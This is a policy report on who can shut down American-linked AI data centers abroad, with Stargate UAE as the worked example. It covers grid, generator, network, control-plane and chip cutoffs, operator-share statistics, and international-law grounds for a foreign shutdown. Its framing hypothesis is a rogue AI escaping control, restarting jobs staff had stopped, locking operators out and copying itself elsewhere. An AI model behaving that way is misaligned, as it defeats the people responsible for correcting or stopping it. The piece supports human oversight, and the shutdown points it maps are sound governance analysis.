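# Host-state jurisdiction over overseas AI data centers and who can shut them down

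## What it takes to shut down a data center in another country

A data center houses computers and the power, cooling and network connections they need. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies are planning very large ones in the Persian Gulf and Southeast Asia, many of which will use American chips and be run by American companies. A data center is subject to the law of the country where it stands, the host state. The company running it is often based in another country, its home state, which has authority over the company but not over the site.

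This division causes little trouble until somebody has to stop a computation. Suppose an AI system in a data center near Abu Dhabi has become a rogue AI, meaning it acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, and a foreign government has a lawful reason to shut it down. That government's officials cannot enter the data center and shut the system down themselves. They have to find out which switches would stop the computation and who can reach them, then get those people to act.

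### The points of cutoff

Cutting grid power to a large data center does not stop its computers, because the site has backup generators to keep them running through a grid failure and batteries to carry the load while the generators start. Grid power arrives over a high-voltage line and passes through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage and circuit breakers can disconnect the line. Engineers in the grid company's control room can usually open those breakers remotely, and a technician at the substation can open them by hand.

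Shutting down a data center also requires cutting off its on-site generation, by closing the fuel valves or opening the breakers between the generators and the computer halls. Some sites have a dedicated power plant next door, which developers build to avoid the long wait for a grid connection, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The grid company cannot cut power to a site that runs entirely on its own plant. Brookings also lists cooling, along with transformers and generators, among the components whose loss can take a large computing cluster offline. Without cooling, chips overheat quickly and their protective circuits shut them down, so the people who run the pumps have a crude way to stop the computers.

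Cutting the network links isolates the computers but leaves them running, and a program whose data are stored on disks inside the building can continue. Isolation may still achieve most of what people outside want against a rogue AI, since a system with no connection cannot copy itself to other computers or act on them. But the cut also ends the operator's remote access, so anyone who intends to send a stop command from abroad has to send it before the carrier cuts the line.

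The operator would send that command through the control plane, the software it uses to start, stop and manage computers remotely. Staff with the right credentials can end a single job, lock out a single customer or power down whole rows of machines, even from another continent. No other shutdown method is as selective. A breaker would also stop every other program in the same hall, including those that handle hospital records and bank transactions. But the control plane depends on a working connection and on credentials that nobody has stolen. A rogue AI with administrator rights might restart what the staff had stopped or lock them out, and they would then need someone on site to trip a breaker.

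The last point of cutoff is the chip and its software. A chip supplier can refuse further deliveries, spare parts and software updates, which degrades a facility over months but doesn't affect a computation in progress. The supplier can also disable chips already installed, but only if its engineers built in a way to do so.

### Claims, companies and people at the breaker

Private companies, as well as the two states, control these switches. The operator is the company that runs the computers or sells the cloud service. It often rents space from a building owner, who supplies power and cooling, and it buys chips from a chip supplier, either directly or through another buyer. The split between operator and building owner matters in an emergency because the owner's technicians work beside the generators but normally cannot tell which program is running on which machine, while the operator's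 engineers can tell but may be far from the building.

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three kinds, and only jurisdiction to enforce normally stops at the border. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules, including some rules for conduct abroad. The United States, for example, taxes its citizens on wages they earn in other countries. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority of a state's courts to hear and decide disputes, as when a German court hears the divorce of a couple who live in Germany but married in Italy. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to carry out rules and judgments by official act. A London bailiff may take a debtor's car from a street in London, but if the car is in Madrid, the creditor has to go to the Spanish authorities.

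The United States could require American companies to stop dangerous computations wherever they run them, including on the system in Abu Dhabi. An American court could hear the case and order a company to comply, but an American marshal could not go to the substation in Abu Dhabi to enforce the order. The marshal could act against the company at home, where it has offices, bank accounts and executives, and the company might then send the stop command itself. A home state's power over a machine abroad therefore usually depends on a company and on that company's access to the machine.

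A legal claim, the operator's cooperation and physical access to the power supply can each exist without the others. A government may have a valid claim against an operator that chooses to fight it in court. An operator willing to shut the data center down may find that its credentials no longer work. A technician in the substation can stop the computers by cutting the building's power without legal authority, though lawyers would call that sabotage.

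### A worked example: Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, the largest American-linked project in the Gulf, divides these roles among several companies. It is a cluster in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, and forms the first part of a 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI campus. For scale, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* cites a think-tank figure of more than 50 megawatts, a twentieth of the cluster's planned capacity, for a single very large AI data center. The partners' joint statement, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (May 2025), says that the Emirati AI company G42 will build the cluster and that OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the networking technology, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. OpenAI's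 *Introducing Stargate UAE* adds that the partners worked out the agreement in close coordination with the US government.

G42 is building Stargate UAE through a subsidiary, Khazna Data Centers, which Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) names as the developer. G42 also funds the project, according to The Decoder. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The building's owner and the host state are therefore closely linked, though separate on paper. Controlling G42 gives Sheikh Tahnoun authority over its staff and access to its buildings, but an order to OpenAI or Oracle would still need some basis in UAE law.

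The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE do not seem to be running yet. The partners originally expected them in 2026, and in December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi investment company Mubadala, promised them for the third quarter of that year (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). By May 2026 the first advanced chips had reached the country, and the UAE's ambassador in Washington expected the phase online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In an August interview, Khazna executive Greg Jasmin described two enclosed 100-megawatt buildings and said he still expected to hand capacity to customers before the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). After the third quarter ended, El Colombiano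 reported on 8 October that the phase was almost finished, but Zanon (2026) wrote on 27 October, in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, that it was unclear how far the work had got. G42 had no confirmed completion date for the remaining 800 megawatts in October 2025, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*. What follows therefore describes who will be able to shut the data center down if the partners keep to their announced roles.

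Emirati companies control the campus's electricity supply from the power plant to the site boundary. According to Zawya's *Energy infrastructure projects announced to advance UAE AI strategy, net zero initiative*, the Abu Dhabi National Energy Company (TAQA) will build, own and run a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra and sell its output to the Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) for 24 years. TAQA's transmission arm will build the lines to new customers. The two companies announced the plant a month before the campus was announced, and they presented it as a contribution to the national AI strategy without mentioning the campus. The way to cut power to the cluster would be to open the breakers on the lines into the site. Stopping the gas plant might not be enough, because the partners also plan to draw on nuclear and solar power and the grid could make up the loss.

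Cutting power to the campus at full size would require some care. Zanon estimates that the whole campus will eventually draw the equivalent of a quarter of current demand. When a grid loses that much load at once, the surplus power can trip other equipment, so its engineers would presumably want to shut the campus down in steps. The difficulty is much smaller while the campus has only its first 200 megawatts.

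The partners have published less about the network. Cisco is to supply equipment and security technology, which does not give it control of the fibre leading out of the site, and the joint statement does not name the carriers. Jasmin told Khaleej Times that connectivity beyond the UAE, like power generation and transmission, is a part of the chain outside Khazna's own buildings. The joint statement also does not specify how OpenAI and Oracle will divide the operation between them. Under the usual arrangement for rented computing, Oracle would manage the machines and OpenAI the programs it runs on them, so each would have its own stop command. If the rogue system were an OpenAI model, OpenAI could end its jobs, but Oracle would have to issue the command if the system belonged to another customer of the cluster.

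The third column of the table lists the state or company that has authority in principle, whether or not a statute or contract provides for the particular order.

| Switch | Who holds it | Who could lawfully order its use | Who could physically use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | TAQA's transmission arm, for the lines it builds to the site | UAE authorities | Control-room engineers and substation technicians in the UAE |
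| On-site generation and cooling | Khazna, assuming that it runs the building it develops | UAE authorities; G42 as Khazna's parent | Plant technicians at the site |
| Network links | Carriers outside the fence; the operators or Khazna inside it | UAE authorities; US authorities for the American operators' own equipment | Carriers' engineers; technicians at the site |
| Control plane | OpenAI and Oracle | US authorities, over the two companies; UAE authorities, over a service on UAE soil | Authorised staff of either company, anywhere with a connection |
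| Chips and their software | Nvidia for deliveries and updates; the partners have not said who will own the installed chips | US authorities, over Nvidia and over exports; UAE authorities, over hardware in the UAE | Nvidia for future supplies; technicians in the halls for the chips themselves |

UAE authorities appear in every row, as they would for almost any site in the country unless the government had agreed to treat it as a data embassy, meaning a facility under another state's law or closed to local officials. American authorities appear only where they can act on an American company or product. US export law, including a July 2026 rule, belongs in the last row. Of the switches in the right-hand column, only the control plane lets someone outside the UAE stop a computation already under way.

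The United States and the host state are most likely to come into conflict over orders to the company running the data center. Brookings notes that host governments may have legal powers to make companies change their operations, and a government could use those powers to order a company to keep a system running. OpenAI or Oracle could then be told by the US government to shut a system down and by the UAE government to keep it running. An engineer in Abu Dhabi could be arrested for shutting it down, while an executive in California could be held in contempt of court for failing to do so. The outcome may depend on which country the person with the credentials is in.

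The campus may also become harder to shut down as it grows. After Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026, Emirati officials began to consider spreading its later phases over several sites, putting some of them underground and adding backup power and cooling, according to people who spoke to Reuters. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and the first phase is to stay where it is. If the officials go ahead, cutting the power would require crews at several substations and several sets of generators, because backup systems designed to withstand an attack would also keep the data centers running through a lawful power cut. The number of operators may grow too, since G42 was in advanced talks in October 2025 to bring Google, Microsoft and others onto the campus, Semafor reported, and each cloud company would have its own control plane.

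Which of the shutdown methods in the table a foreign government can use depends on the host state. If the UAE consents, all of them are available, and the overlap between G42 and the country's security leadership could lead to a quick decision. The UAE would still have reason to prefer using the control plane to cutting the power. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said in the SoftBank Group statement that the platform would let every UAE government agency connect its data to the most advanced AI models, and a blackout would shut down those services along with the rogue system.

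If the host state is slow to act, the home state and the operator can use only the control plane while the host's ministries deliberate. That may be enough if the credentials still work and the operator is willing. A host that refuses could try to prevent this by having carriers block the operator's commands, or by sending Khazna's staff into the data halls to keep the machines on. The home state could then only withhold chips, parts and updates, and the computation would continue in the meantime.

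## Counts of where AI computing sits and who operates it

How much computing abroad the United States could stop through its own companies depends on how much of the world's computing they run, and on whether Stargate UAE, which has two American operators, is typical. Researchers count data centers by operator to look for what lawyers call a jurisdictional hook, a link such as the operator's nationality on which a state can base a legal claim over a facility abroad.

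### A survey of 775 projects

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) probably has the broadest count of operators. The researchers searched 193 countries, excluding data centers in the United States, and found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies to build them. When it returned nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases by hand. They took the details from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed every entry themselves. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE was announced. The conference version (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) has the same figures.

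Few projects disclose how many chips they contain, so the researchers used investment value as a proxy for computing capacity. A $10 billion campus counts a hundred times as much as a $100 million server hall. The projects total $360 billion. The proxy is inaccurate where a buyer gets a bulk discount on chips or construction labor is unusually cheap.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
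|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, anywhere outside the US | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese companies, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Other domestic companies | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for almost half of the investment because their average recorded value is about four times that of the other projects. The foreign-operated share of investment is about 49 percent when Chinese companies' projects in China are not counted as foreign. Richardson and colleagues give 53 percent because they add all investment by Chinese companies to the American total, although most of it is in China.

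Some of the companies in the top row could not stop a particular program. The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services, and their starting list included Equinix, which mainly rents out space, power and cooling. Equinix could cut the power to a tenant's machines but normally has no control plane for the tenant's programs. The search question may also have favored large foreign partnerships because it named them explicitly. Planned projects are not yet working data centers, and the researchers found reports of delays, cancellations or similar setbacks for 12 percent of all projects and 30 percent of those in Malaysia.

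American companies were involved in 93 percent of the AI investment as operators, owners, funders or hardware suppliers, and are known to operate 56 percent. In the rest of that 93 percent, they may be able to withhold money or chips, but as far as anyone knows, they cannot send a shutdown command.

### From operators to a share of world capacity

Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing the United States could claim, by adding the capacity on American soil to the capacity abroad that American companies operate. They took the share on American soil, 54 percent, from Synergy Research Group, a market research company. That leaves 46 percent abroad, of which American companies operate 48 percent:

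0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

With the AI figure of 56 percent in place of 48, the result is 80 percent.

In both results, projects without a known operator, which hold 36 percent of the investment, count as beyond American reach. American companies run 48 of the remaining 64 percentage points, or 75 percent. If they run the same share of the unknown projects, the total rises to 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.75, or about 88 percent. If they run all of them, it rises to about 93 percent. That last case is unlikely, because journalists are more likely to name Microsoft or Amazon as an operator than a small local host, so American companies probably run a smaller share of the unknown projects than of the known ones. On these inputs, the total should be between 76 and 88 percent.

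The 54 percent figure is a bigger problem. Richardson and colleagues use it as the American share of all computing, but the title of the Synergy report shows that it is the American share of hyperscale capacity, meaning the very large data centers of the biggest cloud and internet companies. Their own 775 projects include supercomputers and small government clouds, so the formula multiplies shares of two different groups of facilities. Adding the world's smaller data centers would probably lower the total, because local companies and institutions run many of them. For AI computing alone, the correction would raise the total, because the United States has a larger share of AI chips than of hyperscale capacity.

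A newer location figure, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, covers AI computing specifically. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and data centers, estimated from customs records in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Everyone else has the remaining 18 percent. If China's share is wholly out of American reach, and American companies operate 56 percent of what stands in other countries, the sum becomes:

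0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56 = 0.82

The projects with no known operator now matter much less. The American companies' share is 85 percent if those projects split in the same proportions as the known ones, and 87 percent if American companies operate all of them. No assumption about these projects can raise the share above 90 percent, because a tenth of the computing is in China and run by Chinese operators.

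An error in the Chinese figure could change the result. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used an earlier Epoch dataset, warn that its Chinese numbers cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. In that dataset, which tracks large clusters of AI chips, China accounted for 15 percent of total performance in May 2025 and the United States for about three-quarters, according to Epoch AI. Smuggling makes China's share harder to estimate. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If China held 20 percent of the world's AI computing, and every other country's share shrank in proportion, the 82 percent would fall to 73.

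Counting AI computing by owner avoids having to locate the chips. Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The United States would therefore have a claim over most AI computing through these companies, even before counting other computing on its soil. But *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier AI models do not own the chips they use. An order to stop a particular model might therefore have to go to the developer as well as the chips' owner.

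Since Richardson and colleagues finished collecting data, more governments have announced AI projects with no disclosed foreign partner. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, draws on an index of government AI projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent within months of the index's release in April, and such projects made up roughly half of those added since January. This is only weak evidence that the American-operated share of capacity is falling, because some of these projects may have undisclosed partners and the percentages are not weighted by project size.

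### Territory, provider and chip maker

In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu used cloud companies' websites to study how much AI computing is located in each country and which countries the data centers' owners and the chip makers come from. They covered nine providers from the United States, China and Europe that together hold about 70 percent of the cloud market. They counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, linked data centers that a provider offers to customers as one location.

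The nine providers had 225 regions, of which 132 offered AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of those 132, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. But American companies ran 87 of the AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. So most of the European Union's AI regions belong to foreign companies, whose home governments have a basis for claiming jurisdiction over them. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which draws on the Oxford analysis, puts American chip makers' share above 95 percent.

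These figures provide a check on the 775-project survey. Even if American companies ran all 26 regions in the United States, they would still run 61 of the 106 elsewhere, or 58 percent. That is close to the 56 percent of AI investment that Richardson and colleagues found using a different method and sample. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the Oxford count weights a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand.

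The count also leaves out some of the largest overseas projects. Its nine providers do not include Oracle or G42, so Stargate UAE would not appear in it even at full size. The OECD now publishes an automated version of the count and plans to add Oracle, Huawei and the American company CoreWeave. Its software queries each provider's systems to find which chips a customer can rent in each location, but providers do not disclose how many of those chips they have there. Epoch AI's satellite and permit research fills part of the gap. In September 2026 its database, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing.

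### The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

Nobody seems to have published reliable totals of working AI capacity by operator for any of these three countries. Most available figures describe plans.

The unfinished 5-gigawatt campus dominates announcements about AI computing in the UAE. The Decoder reports that the UAE has excluded Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products. If that holds, any foreign leverage over data centers there will probably be American. Capacity that G42 runs for itself would have an Emirati operator, so the United States would have leverage over it only through the chips.

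Saudi Arabia's announced projects include one of 1.5 gigawatts and two of 1 gigawatt, according to the *Compute Forecast* from the scenario site Europe 2031. The main builder is Humain, a company under the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that Humain had eleven data centers of 200 megawatts each under construction, or 2.2 gigawatts, and a $10 billion partnership with the American chip maker AMD for 500 megawatts of computing. These figures may overlap with the announced projects, so they can't simply be added together. Where Humain operates its own machines, the home state and the host state are the same, and AMD's part in the project does not give Washington a control plane. Humain also has an agreement with the American AI company xAI, which would give Washington a basis for jurisdiction if xAI ran machines in the kingdom. The older survey found both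 American and Chinese operators in Saudi Arabia and in only four other countries.

Malaysia is the clearest case of Chinese-operated capacity, though the evidence is old. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2025) counted the availability zones of the three largest American and three largest Chinese cloud companies as of October 2023. An availability zone is roughly one to three large data centers that a provider runs as a unit. The paper found 219 American zones and 97 Chinese ones in 37 countries and territories outside the United States and mainland China, and every zone in Malaysia was Chinese. At that time, a foreign government that wanted to stop a program in one of the Malaysian zones would have had to ask Malaysia or China, because none of the three American companies had a zone there. Amazon opened a Malaysian region in August 2024, so the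 zones there are no longer all Chinese, but no later count by operator appears to be public.

An American-run data center in Malaysia may have Chinese customers. US export controls generally allowed Chinese companies to rent computing abroad, subject to sanctions screening and limits on use, when Epoch AI described the practice in April 2026. Because jurisdiction attaches to the operator, the United States could order an American cloud company to stop a Chinese customer's program in Malaysia, while China would have to act through the customer.

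Chips shipped to Malaysia may no longer be there. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If so, an estimate of Malaysia's capacity based only on its imports would count those chips in the wrong country, and an order to a Malaysian data center would not affect them.

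### What an operator's nationality leaves open

On the newer figures, the United States could claim 82 percent of the world's AI computing. It has 72 points of that on its own soil, where it can send officials to cut the power. The other 10 points, approximately, are abroad in data centers that American companies operate. The host states also have a claim over those data centers, so the American and foreign shares overlap and do not add up to 100 percent. This tenth of the world's AI computing is still a large amount, and it is the part for which two governments could give the same operator opposite orders.

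A count can identify the operator that would receive such an order, but not whether it would obey. Richardson and colleagues note that actual control also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements, and they recorded none of these for the 775 projects. Their table therefore doesn't distinguish American operators that would comply immediately from those that would fight the order in court.

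American operators may also be scarcest in the countries where Washington would have the most trouble getting the host government to act. Lehdonvirta and colleagues tested whether a country's imports, security ties and history of military disputes with the United States and China predict whether its cloud zones are American or Chinese. In their preferred model, a shift of one standard deviation towards conflict with the United States cut the odds that a zone was American by about a third, after allowing for trade. They take this as a sign that host governments steer their economies away from the cloud companies of hostile powers. The evidence is thin, because the sample has only 37 countries and the effect lost statistical significance when they let each country have its own baseline. But if they are right, American operators are most common in countries whose governments might agree to a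 shutdown anyway.

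## What international law lets one state do to a data center in another

If a host government will not shut a system down, a foreign government needs a rule of international law that permits it to act without the host's consent. Lawyers usually start with the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship, killing eight people on the Turkish ship, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after he came ashore in Constantinople. France disputed Turkey's right to try him, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice (ICJ), ruled for Turkey. The Court held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws, and use their own courts, in cases about conduct abroad. But unless a treaty or custom permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State",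 so Turkey could not have sent police to France to arrest the officer.

Most lawyers now read the first half of the judgment more narrowly and look for a genuine connection between the state and the conduct. The operator's nationality is one connection, which Richardson and colleagues take from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, an American reference work. Harm within the state's territory is another, so a state whose hospitals are attacked from a data center abroad could prosecute the people responsible under its own law.

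### Remote shutdown and the dispute over sovereignty

An official in London may be able to stop a computer in Abu Dhabi remotely, and states disagree about whether doing so breaks the Lotus rule against exercising power on another state's territory without permission. The best-known answer is Rule 4 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which prohibits states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. A group of legal experts wrote the manual at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence center in Estonia. They agreed that an operation violates sovereignty if it damages equipment or usurps a function that belongs to the host government, such as law enforcement. They could not agree on operations with milder effects, such as deleting data. Ending one program on a rented cluster would be a mild effect, but if foreign police did it, the host could still object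 that they had enforced the law on its territory without its consent.

The United Kingdom's position, set out in 2018 by its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, is that sovereignty underlies other rules but a cyber operation is unlawful only if it breaks one of those rules. Examples are the ban on force and the ban on intervention, which means coercing another state in matters it has the right to decide for itself. On this view, British officials could probably shut down a rogue program in Abu Dhabi without breaching either ban, provided they did not disrupt the country's hospitals or power grid. Most states that have taken a position reject the British view, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. The African Union's common position of 2024 goes further and treats any unauthorised access by a state to computers on another's territory as unlawful. The United States has avoided taking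 a position.

More than 100 states have published views on the subject, according to an opinion article in The National (2026), which shares the majority view that most hostile operations violate sovereignty but do not amount to force. The UN has not narrowed the disagreement much. In July 2025, a UN working group ended five years of negotiation with a report that reaffirmed the existing rules. The group had dropped a sentence on when a cyber operation counts as force because of objections.

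None of this applies if the operator stops the program on its own initiative, because only states owe each other respect for sovereignty. If Washington ordered Oracle to stop it, the UAE could argue that the United States had acted on its territory through Oracle, because a company's act can count as the state's own when the company acts on the state's instructions. Washington would reply that it had only regulated an American company at home, and the first half of the Lotus judgment supports that position. A court in the host state need not accept it. In 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan money in American banks, including their foreign branches, and the following year an English judge ordered Bankers Trust to pay a Libyan bank the money in that bank's London account.

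### The host's consent and the host's duty

No general treaty deals with a rogue AI in another country. Truby's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* calls for states to draw up a legal and diplomatic plan for one. Until they do, a government has to rely on general legal grounds for acting. Several of these are in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often apply them.

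Consent is the simplest ground. A foreign state may do on the host's territory whatever the host has validly agreed to, within the limits the host sets, whether or not the system is dangerous. The agreement has to come from someone who can bind the state. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, but the company's permission would not be enough unless he also gave it on behalf of the government. A host can consent in advance, and some treaties that create data embassies specify who may enter or give orders there.

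A host state that withholds consent may itself be breaking international law. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known of the mines and should have warned the ships, because a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts "contrary to the rights of other States". A 2024 article on Verfassungsblog applies this duty to rogue autonomous systems, arguing that a state may be obliged to prevent the harm they cause and that its own failure to do so would be the violation.

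The word "knowingly" matters for data centers because a host government will seldom know what a tenant's program is doing. A victim state should therefore begin by sending the host evidence, since the host's duty depends on what it knows. How much the host must then do depends on factors listed in *Due diligence in international law* (Besson, 2023), including the host's capacity to act, its control over the source of the harm and how severe the harm might be. All three would count against a government whose grid company can cut the data center's power.

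Some states doubt that the duty is binding in cyberspace. The UK points out that UN members wrote it down as a voluntary norm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for a separate basis in human rights law. It says a state's obligation to protect life covers even a misaligned AI that humans no longer control, and extends to people in other countries who are put at risk by activities on the state's territory. To support including people abroad, it relies on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which was dealing with environmental damage and has no authority in the Gulf or Malaysia. As of 2025, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia had also not joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the argument would be harder to use against them than against a European host.

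Even a clear breach by the host would not entitle the injured state to send people into the host's territory. Three weeks after the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the Royal Navy swept the mines without Albania's permission. Britain told the ICJ that it had needed to secure the evidence and was entitled to use self-help. The judges rejected both arguments and declared that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty.

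### Countermeasures and necessity

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state may commit to make another state stop breaking the law. A state attacked by a rogue AI would first have to show that the host state had broken international law. If a private customer had started the AI, its attacks would not count as the host's own acts, so the breach would have to be the host's failure to exercise due diligence. A host that tried competently to stop the AI but failed would not have committed a breach. According to a United Nations note on transboundary harm, the law of state responsibility does not cover harm that occurs despite due care.

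Before taking countermeasures, the injured state normally has to call on the host to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it can skip the notice and the offer if it needs to act urgently. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible as far as possible. A remote command that pauses the program and preserves its data fits these limits better than one that erases it. But a countermeasure is supposed to induce the host to comply, and a foreign agency that shuts the system down does what the host should have done instead. Suspending the landing rights of the host's airline would fit the purpose better but would take much longer to stop a computation.

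A plea of necessity does not require an earlier wrong by the host, which makes it more suitable than countermeasures for a system that nobody meant to release. Under Article 25 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the host or of the international community. A state cannot use the plea if it contributed to the situation, and it may still owe compensation.

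In its commentary on Article 25, the Commission cited the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After other attempts to contain the oil failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn what remained, and no government protested. But the ship lay in international waters. In 1997, the ICJ rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia, finding that the environmental dangers were too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

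A rogue AI that was already disabling hospitals would probably be a grave and imminent peril. A prediction that a system might escape would be closer to Hungary's case. The requirement that the foreign state's action be "the only way" to avert the peril is harder to meet. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI confined to data centers is technically fairly straightforward, while stopping one that has spread to personal computers may not be feasible. If the system is confined and the host is willing to cut the power, the foreign state has another way to stop it. If copies are already running elsewhere, disabling one cluster may no longer protect anybody. The plea is strongest when the system has not yet spread, the host will not act in time, and the operator cannot.

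A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger. If American regulators had approved the system's release despite warnings, the host would cite that approval against an American plea of necessity.

### Self-defence and the Security Council

Necessity and countermeasures do not permit a missile strike on a data center in another state. In the UN Charter, quoted in Carayannis and Draper's article on superintelligence and war, members agree to refrain from the "threat or use of force". The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, in a chapter on cyber sabotage of AI development, lists three exceptions: consent, self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. A remote shutdown might also need one of them. Governments generally agree that a cyber operation is force if its effects resemble those of a physical attack, but Dawn's *Cyber operations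 and international law* notes that some also count a loss of functionality without material damage. Those governments might consider it force to switch off a whole campus from abroad, but probably not to end one customer's program.

Self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, which the ICJ has limited to the gravest forms of force. An AI system that crashed a power grid and killed many people might cause harm on that scale, but it is unclear who the attacker would be. In 2004 the ICJ described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state. The United States and several allies also claim a right to strike armed groups in a country whose government is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, and the United States used this argument to justify its 2014 air strikes in Syria. Mexico and Brazil are among the states that have objected. So far governments have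 applied the doctrine to organised groups of people, and a rogue AI may have no such group behind it.

Recent scholarship only partly fills the gap. An article on the International Law Blog (2026) argues for judging AI operations by objective criteria such as causation and foreseeability, since there may be no evidence of anyone's intention. That would help a victim hold a government responsible for a system it had released, but if no government had released the system, the victim would still have no state to treat as the attacker.

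The "unable" half of the doctrine would seldom apply to a data center, because even a government that cannot defeat an insurgency can usually send technicians to a substation to cut the power. A dispute would therefore mostly be about whether the host was willing to act, and a strike on the territory of an unwilling but peaceful government would be very hard to justify.

Even if a state had a right to use force, it would still need a lawful target. Data centers are normally civilian property, and an attacker may hit one only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. An analysis on Just Security, written after Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, treats it as disputed how these rules apply to cloud computing. It also describes a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, that was reportedly damaged by a drone that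 hit nearby.

The Security Council can avoid most of these problems because its decisions bind every UN member, including the host. It must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a phrase it has interpreted broadly enough to include the 2014 Ebola outbreak. A rogue AI attacking several countries would surely qualify. The Council could then order non-military measures under Article 41, which lists interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" as an example. It could also order the host to cut the power, and authorise force under Article 42 if the host refused.

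Such a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A permanent member may veto it even if the data center is in its own territory or belongs to one of its companies. The Council is therefore most likely to act when the system threatens all five permanent members and benefits none of them. Even then, negotiating a draft might take days.

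### Cutting the link at one's own end

A state needs none of these justifications to cut communications within its own territory. Nearly every country belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, and the members reserve two relevant powers in its constitution.

Article 34 lets a member cut off particular private telecommunications that "may appear dangerous to the security of the State", or that break its laws or offend public order or decency. The member must follow its national law, so its officials need a domestic legal basis for the order. The words "may appear" set a low standard of proof. The member must usually notify the office of origin when it stops a private telegram, but the article contains no such duty for other private traffic, which would include a rented cluster's connections.

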